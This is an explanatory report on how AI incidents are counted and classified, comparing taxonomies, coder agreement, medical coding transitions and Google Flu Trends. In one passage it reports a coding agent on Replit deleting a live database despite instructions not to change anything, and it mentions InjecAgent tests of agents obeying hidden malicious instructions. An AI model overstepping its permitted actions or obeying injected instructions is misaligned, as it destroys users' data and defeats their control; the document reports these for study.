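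Some records describe separate but similar failures of the same system. McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022), in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*, discuss Israeli security forces' use of facial recognition at checkpoints for Palestinians. The AI Incident Database had received at least nine reports about it but recorded no incident, because none described a known misidentification. If the system started misidentifying people and every case came to light, the editors would soon be overwhelmed. McGregor and colleagues therefore proposed the "variant", a separate event that involves the same system as a known incident and has similar causes and harm. The first misidentification would be the incident, and later ones would be its variants.

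The 2026 guide keeps all three conditions. If the system behind either event is unknown, editors should normally link the two as related incidents instead of merging them. They may also give a repeated event its own incident if merging would hide something important, such as a different location or official response. These rules suit an archive that people search for examples, but a statistician counting incidents may find a failure that happened 1,000 times recorded as one incident with some variants, and two unusual failures recorded as two.

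Atherton and McGregor allow both a campaign and an event within it to count as incidents. An influence operation can be one incident, and a fake video within it can be another if the video has, for example, its own date, victim or consequences. Editors link the two records but should not create one for every post. Anyone who adds up incidents without checking these links may count the video twice.

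*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024), written by the database's editors, draws on more than 750 incidents, including some that are hard to catalogue. One is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when officials began using the algorithm, and the harm continued long afterwards, as many children went into foster care. The database records the whole scandal as one incident, though each family's experience could arguably count as its own. Under the 2026 guide, an ongoing harm normally takes the date when it first occurred, so a chart of incidents by year would show many years of harm as a single point.

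Some sources make it impossible to count repeated failures separately. Reports on crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot often lack the technical details to distinguish one crash from another, and one incident covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal accidents.

Harm to society is even harder to count. Paeth and colleagues cite a report that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud disproportionately to people who already doubted the result. The editors recorded this as an incident because it might have damaged public debate, though it isn't clear that it harmed any particular viewer. The 2026 guide seems stricter. If a source gives only a statistical pattern, with no identifiable events, editors should file it as an "issue", the database's term for a risk that has not yet led to a known incident.

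### Twelve entries, or 110,025 harms

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) shows how much these decisions can affect a count of harm. The researchers searched two databases for 2024 and 2025 to find out how often AI chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them, when American users sought support.

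An AI model picked out the matching entries in the AI Incident Database and estimated a range for the number of harms in each. It found two entries for 2024, with one harm each, and 12 for 2025, with an estimated total of 10,014 to 110,025 harms. The researchers read the 12 and found that six described individual people and three reported safety tests in which chatbots had given bad replies to testers. The other three were composite stories: a warning from the American Psychological Association, a statement by OpenAI on how many users show signs of suicidal thinking, and a study of chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

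Nearly all of the 10,014 to 110,025 harms come from OpenAI's statement and the study of characters, neither of which is a list of harmful events. Many of the users in OpenAI's figure may have received a good reply. Under the October 2026 guide, sources like these would normally count as issues rather than incidents, unless they also described specific events.

The OECD's AI Incidents Monitor had the opposite problem. Mengesha and colleagues found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and composite stories, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025 (in which they counted four harms). The monitor's software groups news articles within a rolling four-day window, so a story that returns to the news a week later can become a new entry. One death could produce three entries if news outlets cover it when it happens, again months later when the family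 sues, and again months after that when the company settles.

A headline could give the count for 2025 as 12 entries, 77 entries, 110,025 harms or three cases. The two searches weren't identical, since the researchers limited the OECD search to certain types of AI and harm, but this can't explain differences of several orders of magnitude.

Mengesha and colleagues treat database counts as a minimum, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number on record, and they build their main estimate from data on chatbot use instead. Treating a count as a minimum is right when the records are distinct, confirmed cases, but not when 77 entries describe three cases or when the total depends on a model's guess about a composite story.

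### Choosing a unit and testing the rule

The best unit to count depends on the purpose. *Long-term trends in population-based hospitalisation rates for myocardial infarction in England* reports heart attacks in three ways: all hospital admissions, people admitted at least once in a year, and people admitted for the first time on record. A hospital planning its beds needs the count of all admissions, while someone asking whether prevention works would do better with the count of people admitted for the first time. AI companies and incident databases face similar choices about what to count.

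| Question | Suitable unit | Problem with a common alternative |
|---|---|---|
| How often does the model reply badly? | Reply | A count of users hides repeated bad replies to one person |
| How many users may need help this week? | User-week | A few people who write a lot can dominate a count of messages |
| How many users have recently started to show signs of crisis? | Person, after a period without flags | Weekly counts include the same people again |
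| Are several accounts working together? | Campaign | Each conversation may look harmless |
| What kinds of failure should engineers fix? | Incident, with its variants | A count of reports partly measures press interest |
| How many people did AI harm? | Harmed person | One incident may cover a dozen deaths or none |

Whoever counts the events should choose the grouping rule before seeing the results, and publish it. Otherwise they can too easily pick the rule that gives the most convenient answer. An agency that moved from a 14-day to a 28-day window could report a 20% fall in bone complications without any change in the patients.

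The analyst should then run a sensitivity check by repeating the count with shorter and longer gaps. Chin and colleagues tried nine combinations of time windows for a model that uses sinus infections and other illnesses to identify people with an immune disorder. The model scored 0.787 with their preferred windows and from 0.741 to 0.788 across the nine combinations, where 0.5 is chance. They concluded that the exact windows were not critical. But a similar model that counted visits without grouping them scored 0.758, so the check also showed that grouping did worse than not grouping with at least one combination.

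An AI company could run the same kind of check on its own logs without labeling any new conversations, because the flags would stay the same and only the grouping would change.

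## What do fixed categories fail to show?

Fixed categories can hide harm in three ways. The scheme may have no category for the harm, the category may name the injury but not its cause, or a coder may file the case under "other", where nobody looks at it again. All three happen with billing codes and have counterparts in the taxonomies researchers use to sort AI incidents.

### How harm disappears from billing codes

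In the second half of 2019, American hospitals admitted more than 2,000 people with severe lung injuries from vaping. The American version of the ICD had no code for these injuries until April 2020. Before then, hospitals recorded them under codes such as J68.0, for lungs inflamed by chemicals or fumes, so an analyst couldn't tell a vaping injury from one caused by an accident with cleaning products.

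The woman with gastritis could be missed in a different way. The ICD has a code for gastritis caused by alcohol, K29.2, but none for gastritis caused by aspirin, so her claim shows the cause only if the coder adds T39.015A. The German hospitals described earlier coded more than a third of their drug harm as an illness without recording that a drug caused it. A widespread drug rash is less likely to be missed because its code, L27.0, already includes a drug as the cause.

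If a new drug fits none of the catalog's drug groups, the coder uses T50.995A, for an adverse effect of "other" drugs. If the doctor's notes don't identify the drug, the coder uses T50.905A, for an adverse effect of "unspecified" drugs. A rise in "other" suggests that the catalog needs a new code, while a rise in "unspecified" suggests that doctors need to write better notes. An analyst who adds the two counts together can't see which one rose.

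### What the main AI taxonomies sort by

The AI Incident Database hosts several taxonomies, and they sort the same incidents by different things.

| Taxonomy | Sorts incidents by | Example labels | Has little or no place for |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET harm framework | Who suffered what harm, and whether it happened or only might | Physical injury, financial loss, violation of privacy | The technical reason for the failure |
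| Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) | The system's purpose, its technology and what went wrong technically | Autonomous driving, visual object detection, generalization failure | The harm itself |
| MIT causal taxonomy | Who or what caused the harm, whether on purpose, and when | AI, unintentional, post-deployment | The kind of harm |
| MIT domain taxonomy | The type of risk, in seven domains and 24 subdomains | Misinformation, malicious actors | How badly anyone was hurt |

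CSET, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, separates tangible harm, such as an injury, from intangible harm, such as bias, and lets users add new categories. It counts an incident as AI harm only if an identifiable entity experienced a harm that someone can directly link to an AI system's behavior. Many incidents in the AI Incident Database don't meet this definition. The database's *CSETv1 Charts* shows that 21 of 28 incidents in transportation and storage meet it, but only 6 of 15 in education. The definition therefore changes which sectors look dangerous.

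GMF has a different gap. It covers technical failures, but a deepfake that fools voters may involve none, because the software did what its user wanted. Paeth and colleagues suggest not applying GMF to such incidents. The MIT domain taxonomy, which its developers built for risks rather than past events, has no specific category for deaths or lost money. Mylius (2025), in *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, therefore added a separate severity scale, based on CSET's work, that covers ten kinds of harm.

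### One death under four schemes

In March 2018 an Uber test car in autonomous mode struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 4* collects 25 reports about her death. Fortune (2019) reported that federal investigators found the car's radar had detected her about 5.6 seconds before the impact, but "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

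Under CSET's definitions, Herzberg's death is an actual, tangible harm to a person's health in the transportation sector. The car falls at the middle of CSET's three levels of autonomy because a safety driver sat behind the wheel and could have taken over. But a car that never detected Herzberg would get the same labels as one that detected her and misjudged what she was.

Under GMF, the goal is autonomous driving and the technology includes visual object detection. The technical failure might be "generalization failure", meaning the system coped badly with a situation unlike those its developers had prepared it for. Annotators mark each label as "known" or "potential", so someone working from the first news stories could have chosen "potential" and changed it to "known" after the investigation. The GMF labels would be the same if the car had stopped before hitting her.

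A labeler using the MIT causal taxonomy would probably classify the death as unintentional and caused by AI, which leaves out the designers and the safety driver. The timing is harder to classify. The taxonomy counts a system as deployed once end users, and not just developers, are using it. Uber was still testing this car, so "pre-deployment" seems correct, though someone who counts driving on public roads as deployment could reasonably disagree. In the domain taxonomy, the death would fall under "lack of capability or robustness", along with failures that hurt nobody.

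An engineer would most need to know that the designers failed to plan for jaywalkers, but none of these labels fits that failure well. GMF comes closest to recording this, because its annotators also save passages from the reports and explain their choices in free text. An engineer would still have to read that text to find similar cases.

Counting a case under a single label also misses part of the problem when more than one label fits. Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT could go under "false or misleading information", because of what the chatbot told him, or under "overreliance and unsafe use", because he believed it.

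### How few incidents have labels

In 2024, Paeth and colleagues reported that the database held more than 750 incidents, of which 214 (at most 29%) had CSET labels and 188 (at most 25%) had GMF labels. CSET annotated nearly 300 incidents between June 2022 and June 2024 and then stopped, but the database kept growing. By May 2026, the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *How is AI harming us?* covered 1,600 of its incidents, so fewer than one in five had labels from CSET's annotators.

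The tracker covers 1,600 incidents because a language model labels them. In July 2026, the AI Incident Database's *MIT* page had labels from the same project for 988 incidents.

The AI Incident Database's *GMF* page doesn't give a current total, but its most common known goals are autonomous driving (37 incidents), face recognition (24) and chatbots (18). That mix looks more like the AI of the late 2010s than of 2026. The counts mainly reflect which incidents annotators have labeled so far, so they are a poor guide to which systems fail most often.

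### When "other" is small

Of the 988 incidents with MIT labels, only eight have "other" as the cause, and 12 have "other" as the intent. These low counts may not mean that the categories fit well, because the model may have picked a named category whenever it could. The "other" category for causes also includes both causes that are neither human nor AI and causes that are unclear, two problems that the ICD keeps apart. CSET's list of sectors separates "other" (three incidents) from "unclear" (one).

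A broad category can hide as much detail as "other" does. About a quarter of the 988 incidents (253) are in "lack of capability or robustness", which covers almost any system that doesn't work reliably. Of all the incidents, 97% are "post-deployment", so that field hardly distinguishes them.

It is better to state when a scheme doesn't apply. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 types of security weakness or marked them "out of scope". The researchers treated "out of scope" as a correct answer for something like a biased hiring tool, which does harm but isn't a security weakness in a language model. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) marked 36 of 487 records as outside the security taxonomy they used. When the sources didn't establish a fact, they recorded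 it as missing instead of guessing.

Their registry also includes failures that a safety test can miss because it has no category for them. InjecAgent tests whether AI agents obey malicious instructions hidden in material they read, so an attacker triggers the failure in all 1,054 of its cases. The registry has 92 failures with no attacker, and an agent that passes every InjecAgent case could still fail in this way. In one of them, a coding agent on the Replit platform reportedly deleted a live database despite repeated instructions not to change anything.

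### How often coders agree

CSET had two people classify each incident independently, then used peer review and random checks. Better definitions and examples reduced the differences between coders but did not remove them. Paeth and colleagues attribute the remaining differences partly to the coders' different cultural and personal experiences.

In the MIT AI Incident Tracker's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research read the same reports on ten incidents and rated the severity of ten kinds of harm in each. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.31, even though the measure gives partial credit for near misses. Their agreement was higher, at 0.56, on the risk levels in the European Union's AI Act.

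The reviewers then settled their differences, and the researchers compared eight language models' labels with the agreed ones. On severity, domain and cause, several models matched or beat the level of agreement between the two reviewers. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight did worse than chance. After the researchers clarified the instructions, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 matched or beat the reviewers' level of agreement on all five taxonomies they tested.

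This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The human figure for severity is only 0.31, so a model can match it and still score poorly. The comparison also favors the models. Both people's mistakes lower the agreement between them, but the models were compared with agreed labels, from which discussion had already removed some of the mistakes. The researchers revised the instructions on the same ten incidents they used for the final score, and for three of the taxonomies, a single incident changes the share of matching labels by ten percentage points. They call the study a pilot and plan a larger one that holds some incidents back for the final score.

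Other comparisons also suggest that models are about as consistent as people, and that neither is very consistent. Mengesha and colleagues found agreement of 0.56 between human coders and 0.69 between AI and human coders in identifying injuries that involved vehicles, though the study had few raters. Mylius estimated from spot checks in 2025 that the model's severity rating differed from a human's by one or two points in about 20% of incidents.

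*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) shows how a correct total can hide wrong labels. One of the researchers labeled 100 incidents without seeing the models' answers. The researcher and the models each found overreliance on AI in 37 incidents, but they agreed on only 26 of them. The totals matched because the models' 11 false positives offset their 11 misses. (The paper also says that the models had labeled half of the sample as overreliance, which doesn't fit the 37 in its table.)

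### Sorting by mechanism

Categories can be useless even when coders agree on them. Wu (2026), in *When Errors Become Narratives*, studied 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal assistant built from AI models and about 40 scheduled jobs. During each failure, all the system's automated checks showed it as healthy.

Wu first sorted the failures by the job or file that had failed. He dropped that scheme because the same mistake kept appearing in unrelated jobs, so knowing where one failure had happened did not help to prevent the next. He then sorted the failures by five mechanisms, such as error messages that lose their content before they reach a person, and forgotten deployment steps. One automatic check could then search the whole system for the same mistake.

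In one failure, a bug put error messages into the material for a nightly summary, and the AI model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis" that had never happened. (Hugging Face is a website for sharing AI models.) The location scheme would put this failure under the summary job, and the MIT domain taxonomy would probably put it under misinformation. Only Wu's label leads to the bug, because it describes a model turning bad input into a plausible story, and the most important fix was to send the error messages somewhere else.

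Wu and the AI model Claude, which had helped build the system, did the sorting without independent coders. More seriously, the study could include only failures that someone eventually noticed. A person reading the assistant's output caught about 70% of these, and the longest lasted 60 days. There may have been others that nobody found.

Wu also checked whether the system's existing audits could have prevented 15 of the failures, and found that they would not have fully caught any of them. Twelve of the 15 involved something that no audit had ever considered, which Wu calls a "blank category". During the 60-day failure, the operating system had blocked several diagnostic tools, so they returned nothing. The system recorded this as normal because it had no category for a check that was blocked.

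### Searching without choosing the harm first

Drug safety researchers partly address the problem of blank categories by searching every category at once. The tree-based scan statistic, often called TreeScan after its software, arranges diagnosis codes in a tree, with specific conditions as leaves and related conditions on the same branch. *Drug Adverse Event Detection in Health Plan Data* gives the example of a paralyzed bowel, a single leaf on the large branch for digestive diseases. The method checks every level of the tree for an excess of diagnoses among a drug's users. The CDC and the FDA use versions of it, according to *Applying prospective tree-temporal scan statistics to genomic surveillance data*.

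Suppose an analyst compares a new drug with an older one that has the same number of similar users. If the drugs are equally safe, about half the cases of any illness should occur among users of the new drug. Here are invented counts for four related stomach conditions:

| Condition | New drug | Older drug | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 5 | 1.5 |
| B | 9 | 4 | 1.0 |
| C | 11 | 5 | 1.2 |
| D | 10 | 4 | 1.3 |
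| **Whole branch** | 42 | 18 | 4.9 |

The score is a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how much better the counts fit a raised risk than no difference. With c cases on the new drug, n cases in total and an expected E = n ÷ 2, it is:

score = c × ln(c ÷ E) + (n − c) × ln((n − c) ÷ (n − E))

None of the four conditions is convincing alone. Even the clearest, 12 cases against 5, would happen by chance about 7% of the time. For the branch as a whole, the chance of a result at least this extreme is about one in 750. The tree can therefore reveal a harm that has no code of its own, as long as coders put the cases under neighboring codes. If they scatter the cases among codes for the lungs, skin and nerves, no small branch will group them together.

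A one-in-750 result is weaker evidence if the software has tested 1,000 leaves and branches, because something that unlikely may well turn up somewhere by chance. TreeScan uses simulation to correct for all these tests, including those on overlapping branches. It generates, say, 9,999 datasets in which the drugs are equally safe, and records the highest score anywhere in the tree for each one. If 200 of those scores are at least as high as the score from the real data, the corrected p-value is 201 ÷ 10,000, or about 2%.

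Researchers can leave the timing open as well. *Active surveillance for adverse events of influenza vaccine safety* looked for diagnoses that clustered in any of many possible periods after a flu shot. It compared vaccinated patients with themselves at other times, so traits that don't change, such as sex, could not distort the result. *High‐Throughput Screening Using the Self‐Controlled Tree‐Based Scan Statistic* reversed the search, starting from one harm, severe liver injury, and looking through a tree of drugs for possible causes.

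A high score is only a reason to investigate. *Tree‐temporal scan statistics for safety signal detection in vaccine clinical trials* describes such alerts as a first step and notes that a stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but more missed harms. TreeScan also depends on the codes, so it misses any harm that leads to claims without a relevant diagnosis.

### What clustering adds and what it misses

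Clustering tools such as Anthropic's Clio can reveal a topic that nobody had named, which TreeScan can't do unless the cases already share a branch. But a group's appearance on Clio's map doesn't show that it is larger than expected. Showing that would require comparing the group with a baseline, such as last month's traffic, and correcting for the number of groups compared. An AI company could in principle use a tree-based scan to compare traffic across Clio's hierarchy before and after a model update, although none of the studies here includes such a scan.

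Neither method is good at finding a single rare case. A scan needs enough cases to stand out from chance. Clio's sorting method, k-means, puts every conversation into some group, so the only user asking about an unusual poison may be grouped with hundreds of people asking about garden pests. If a model reads 50 of the group's 500 summaries before titling the group, it has only a 10% chance of reading that user's summary. A classifier could find the user if someone had already thought of that danger. Otherwise, somebody has to notice the case and report it.

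### Several taxonomies or one standard

The AI Incident Database has favored using several taxonomies from the start. The database's *The First Taxonomy of AI Incidents* argues that reasonable people will have good reasons to classify the same incident differently. Sidhu and colleagues add that conflicting taxonomies do less damage than conflicting legal definitions. Someone eventually has to reconcile legal definitions because they determine what a company must report, but a database can store several sets of labels for one incident. Herzberg's case supports keeping several sets, because the CSET labels record that she died and the GMF labels record more about why.

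People want one standard so that they can add up and compare incidents. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) argues that existing databases differ so much in structure and detail that it is hard to combine their data across sectors and regions. In health care, TreeScan works on claims from thousands of hospitals only because they all use the same tree of codes. But a standard can become outdated. Sidhu and colleagues point out that a taxonomy of AI methods from before transformers, the design behind today's language models, would now put most incidents under "other".

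The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they are mostly talking about different information. Databases could all record the same basic facts, such as the date, the system, who was hurt and whether the harm actually happened, and still let researchers add their own taxonomies. The original reports matter more than either, because anyone who has the reports on Herzberg's death can reclassify it under a scheme that includes jaywalkers.

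## What happens to a trend when the codes or classifiers change?

Measurement drift is a change in counts that comes from how people record or identify cases rather than how often the cases occur. It can happen overnight when someone changes the codes, definitions or software. When the United States replaced its billing codes in 2015, the broadest totals barely moved, but many detailed categories rose or fell by 20% or more. The best protection is to classify the same records under both the old scheme and the new one. AI companies can do this more easily than hospitals if they still have the old conversations.

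### The day American billing codes changed

On October 1, 2015, nearly all American hospitals, doctors and insurers switched their billing from ICD-9-CM, which had about 14,500 diagnosis codes, to ICD-10-CM, which has about 71,500. The same-day switch created a natural experiment. Patients' health didn't suddenly change that day, so if the recorded rate of a diagnosis jumped in October, the new coding was probably the cause.

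*Diagnostic Category Prevalence in 3 Classification Systems* (Ellis, Hsu and colleagues, 2020) examined the 2010 to 2017 claims of privately insured Americans under 65, covering 2.1 billion person-months (a person-month is one person insured for one month). Few analysts count thousands of diagnosis codes one by one, so the researchers tested three existing ways of grouping them. The World Health Organization groups codes into chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) has its own groups, which it uses to adjust payments to insurers, and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) has a third set.

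| Grouping | Categories | Categories that jumped or dropped by at least 20% |
|---|---|---|
| WHO chapters | 19 | 0 |
| HHS | 127 | 20 (16%) |
| AHRQ | 282 | 46 (16%) |

The chapters looked stable because most codes that moved between categories stayed within the same chapter. Under the old scheme, a doctor might record diabetes and low blood sugar as two separate codes, and the HHS grouping would not necessarily count the patient as having a complication of diabetes. The new scheme has a single code for diabetes with low blood sugar, which the HHS grouping does count as a complication. At the switch, diabetes with chronic complications rose by 92%, while diabetes without complications fell by 19%. The second category was much larger, so the changes nearly cancel out in the chapter that contains both, with about 25 more people per 10,000 in the first category and 22 fewer in the second.

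The choice of grouping can matter more than the codes. In the same claims, heart attacks rose by 131.5% under the HHS grouping but did not change meaningfully under AHRQ's. In 2015 HHS started to include a common type of heart attack called non-STEMI, which AHRQ had included all along. Someone who used only the HHS figures might have mistaken this change in definition for a real rise in heart attacks.

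Some effects took longer to appear. Coders rarely used certain new codes in 2015 and 2016, including some for preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition, but used them more regularly in 2017. A slow rise like this is harder to recognize as an artifact than a jump on October 1.

### The same switch with different results

Mainor, Morden and colleagues (2018), in *ICD-10 Coding Will Challenge Researchers*, used every Medicare hospital claim to compare the last quarter of 2015 with the last quarter of 2014, then subtracted the average change between earlier fourth quarters. When they converted two widely used sets of disease definitions with the government's translation software, the results ranged from an 8.9% fall for cardiac arrhythmias to a 10.9% rise for psychoses.

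Definitions from Medicare's data warehouse worked better. After the warehouse fixed a mistake, their largest changes were a 3.2% rise in chronic lung disease and a 1.8% fall in depression. An earlier version had shown a 20% jump in asthma because its asthma list included three codes for another lung disease. The jump disappeared when the researchers removed those codes.

*Impact of ICD-10-CM Transition on Mental Health Diagnoses Recording* (Stewart, Lu and colleagues, 2019) found a change in the opposite direction for psychosis. In ten American health systems, the monthly rate of diagnoses of psychosis other than schizophrenia fell from 48 to 33 per 100,000 members when they switched to ICD-10-CM. Rates for the other seven types of mental illness studied stayed about the same. These results don't contradict the Medicare study's, because the patients and definitions differed.

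The drop probably came from the search tool in these systems, which suggests codes when a doctor types a few words. At one site, the software had linked 31 phrases to the old code for unspecified psychosis, and 11 of them contained the word "confusion". After the switch, it linked those phrases to other codes, such as disorientation, or to none. A second site had only one such phrase, and its psychosis rate fell less. The fall was also largest among patients aged 65 and over, who are more likely to be confused because of dementia or physical illness.

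Stewart and colleagues checked the software at only two sites and didn't read patients' charts, so this explanation is uncertain. They suspect that the new, lower rate is more accurate, because many of the old diagnoses in older adults had turned out to be wrong. A doctor who typed the same word about the same patient in September and October could have produced two different codes. Similarly, when an AI company replaces a classifier, the same conversation can get a different label.

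Canada's earlier move to the tenth revision seems to have gone more smoothly. *Implementation of ICD-10 in Canada* reports very minor changes in the recorded illnesses that researchers use to adjust for how sick patients are. But good results in one country may not hold in another. When Mainor and colleagues applied a Canadian team's carefully matched code lists to Medicare claims, recorded dementia rose by 8.5 percentage points.

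### A stable total with unstable parts

American health agencies track severe maternal morbidity, a measure of life-threatening complications during childbirth. An early study of the code switch found that the rate dropped by 6 per 10,000 deliveries and that a long rise seemed to have reversed. Hirai, Owens and colleagues (2022), in *Trends in Severe Maternal Morbidity in the US*, checked the code lists by translating them in both directions. They added 83 missing codes to the new list and 23 to the old one, and removed some that didn't fit. With the corrected lists, the estimated change at the switch over the same years as the early study was zero, give or take about 4 per 10,000, so the apparent improvement in mothers' health was probably due to missing codes.

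The measure combines 20 complications and procedures, some of which still jumped. Here are some of the rates per 10,000 deliveries:

| | January–September 2015 | 2016 | 2019 | Estimated jump at the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal clotting throughout the body | 28.2 | 19.8 | 21.2 | −7.9 |
| Eclampsia (seizures in pregnancy) | 6.6 | 10.4 | 6.9 | +4.3 |
| Blood clots and air bubbles that block vessels | 2.2 | 3.1 | 3.0 | +1.2 |
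| Mechanical ventilation | 4.8 | 4.9 | 4.7 | −0.4 (not significant) |
| **Any of the 20** | 73.1 | 72.0 | 79.7 | −3.2 (not significant) |

A hospital that started a program against dangerous clotting in October 2015 could have credited it with a fall of more than a quarter, most of which probably came from the new codes. Recorded eclampsia jumped and then returned to its old level, so a study ending in 2016 would have given a very different impression from one ending in 2019.

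The change in the total is not statistically significant, but the switch may still have affected it. The 95% confidence interval runs from a drop of 6.9 to a rise of 0.6, so the new codes could have missed nearly a tenth of the cases.

### Coding the same records twice

The most direct way to measure the effect of a new scheme is to apply both schemes to the same records. The United States moved its death certificates to the tenth revision of the International Classification of Diseases (ICD-10) in 1999. *A narrative review of the impact of the transition to ICD-10* (Kusnoor, Blasingame and colleagues, 2019) describes a study that coded 1.85 million deaths from 1996 under both the previous revision and the tenth. Although the deaths were the same, under the tenth revision Alzheimer's disease entered the top ten causes in eighth place and chronic liver disease dropped out.

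The comparability ratio for a cause of death is the number of deaths assigned to it under the new scheme divided by the number under the old one. Analysts can divide later counts by this ratio to put them on the old scale. For example, recorded maternal deaths rose by 13% from 1998 to 1999, but the rise was not statistically significant after researchers applied the ratio.

This takes hospitals a lot of work, because someone has to return to each patient's chart and code it again. In October 2015, coders took an average of 44 minutes per hospital record in one large sample. A weaker check that takes less work is to translate the code list in two ways and compare the counts. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative did this for heart attacks, strokes and angioedema (sudden swelling under the skin). Agreement between the two translations is reassuring, but both could miss the same code.

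### Separating a jump from a trend

When nobody has coded the records twice, researchers can look for a break in the trend, using a method called interrupted time series. Slavova, Costich and colleagues (2018), in *Interrupted time series design*, applied it to 72 months of hospital stays for injuries in Kentucky. For each measure they fitted this equation:

Y = β₀ + β₁ × month + β₂ × switch + β₃ × months since the switch + error

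Y is the measure in a given month, such as the percentage of injuries that hospitals coded as accidents. β₀ is the starting level, and β₁ is the monthly trend before the switch. The "switch" variable is 0 before October 2015 and 1 from then on, so β₂ is the sudden jump at the switch. β₃ is the change in the monthly trend afterwards. The error term covers whatever the rest of the equation doesn't explain. One month's error often resembles the previous month's, which can make the estimates seem more certain than they are, so the researchers adjusted for this where necessary.

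The share of injuries coded as accidents had been rising by about 0.04 percentage points a month, then jumped by 3.34 points when the codes changed. The share coded as "undetermined intent" fell by 3.39 points. A new coding rule explains both changes. If the notes don't mention intent, coders must now record an accident, and they may use "undetermined" only if the notes state that the intent can't be determined.

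The recorded share of assaults also began to rise after the new codes took effect in October 2015, but violence probably did start to increase that year. No new coding rule seemed to explain the rise, and when the researchers tried other dates for the break in the number of assaults, March 2015 fit best. Death certificates also showed Kentucky's homicide rate rising from 4.6 per 100,000 people in 2014 to 6.9 in 2016.

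The method can't separate the effects of two changes that happen in the same month, and it can make a temporary disruption look lasting. In Kentucky, the share of injury records with a code for the cause fell from 91.7% in September to 83.7% in October, then recovered to 91.6% in November. The disruption was worse in some states. *Impact of ICD-9-CM to ICD-10-CM coding transition* (Sebastião, Metzger and colleagues, 2021) estimated a drop of 22.8 percentage points in Nevada, compared with 3.7 across the 12 states studied.

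A control outcome can help with this problem. It should follow the same real-world changes as the measure, but the new codes must not be able to affect it. Hirai and colleagues used in-hospital deaths, which are recorded without a diagnosis code, and found no significant jump. This was a fairly weak test, because so few women die in childbirth that the confidence interval ran from a small fall to an increase of more than half. They also looked at the two complications or procedures whose codes had exact equivalents in the new scheme, and neither jumped.

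### When Google used its logs to track the flu

Google Flu Trends, which ran from 2008 to 2015, is probably the closest precedent for measuring people's health from a company's usage logs. It estimated the percentage of doctor visits that were for flu-like illness by counting flu-related searches. Google started with the 50 million most common searches and kept the 45 whose popularity best matched the CDC's reports from doctors between 2003 and 2007. Google could produce its estimates in about a day, compared with about a week for the CDC to publish its figures.

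*Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) compared Google's estimates with doctors' reports over ten flu seasons. The original model picked up only about 3% of the extra illness that doctors reported in the first wave of the 2009 flu pandemic. *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues at Google and the CDC, 2011) describes how Google then updated the model using data from that wave. The new version's estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011 to September 2013. At the peak of the 2012–13 season, it estimated that 10.6% of visits were for flu-like illness, when the true figure was 6.1%.

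The estimates still rose and fell at roughly the right times. The squared correlation between Google's national figures and the CDC's was 0.90 that season, where 1 is a perfect correlation. As with Clio's concern ratings, a high correlation doesn't show that the level is right.

Olson and colleagues suspected that people had changed how they searched, and that recent epidemics had affected different places and age groups from those in the data Google used to build the model. Alarming news coverage may also have led healthy people to search for flu symptoms in the winter of 2012–13, but it is unlikely to explain two years of errors.

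Google had also changed the search engine. In June 2011 it began to suggest additional searches, and by February 2012 it was showing possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a fever or cough. Either change could have increased flu-related searches even if no more people had the flu. This explanation is plausible, but outsiders couldn't test it properly because Google never published the full list of 45 searches.

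Some researchers think critics of Google Flu Trends went too far. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, point out that the CDC's first figures are incomplete and that the agency revises them for weeks. In a normal season, Google's average squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first figures, a much smaller gap than earlier comparisons suggested, but in 2012–13 it was about 33 times that of the CDC's first figures. A simple correction using the previous three weeks of data would have cut that season's error by 80%. *Adaptive nowcasting of influenza outbreaks using Google searches* found that Google's data improved estimates of current flu levels by 16% to 53% when researchers kept updating the model.

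Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, who were among the critics, agreed in *Twitter* (2014) that other big data projects need not have the same problems. I think the defenders are right that the searches contained useful information. But their corrections work because thousands of doctors' offices send the CDC fresh counts every week. An AI company that estimates how many of its users are suicidal has no such count to correct its estimate against.

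### What can change in an AI company's count

When OpenAI published its October 2025 figures, it warned that later figures might not be directly comparable because its tools keep changing. It also expected the estimates to shift as it refined its taxonomies and methods and as users' behavior changed. At least five things can change such a figure even if the number of people in distress stays the same, and rescoring old conversations with a new classifier corrects for only some of them.

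| What changes | Invented example | Does rescoring old conversations help? |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier | A new version recognizes more indirect hints | Yes |
| Taxonomy | The company adds milder signs of distress | Yes |
| User population | More teenagers sign up | No, but separate figures by age would |
| Product | The app shows a crisis hotline sooner, so users type less | No |
| AI model | Warmer replies encourage users to confide more | No |

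The study of companion chatbots described earlier offers some direct evidence of the first problem, since its labels shifted when a different model assigned them. None of the company studies described so far reports how an old and a new version of a harm classifier scored the same conversations, so we don't know how much a change of classifier affects the published figures.

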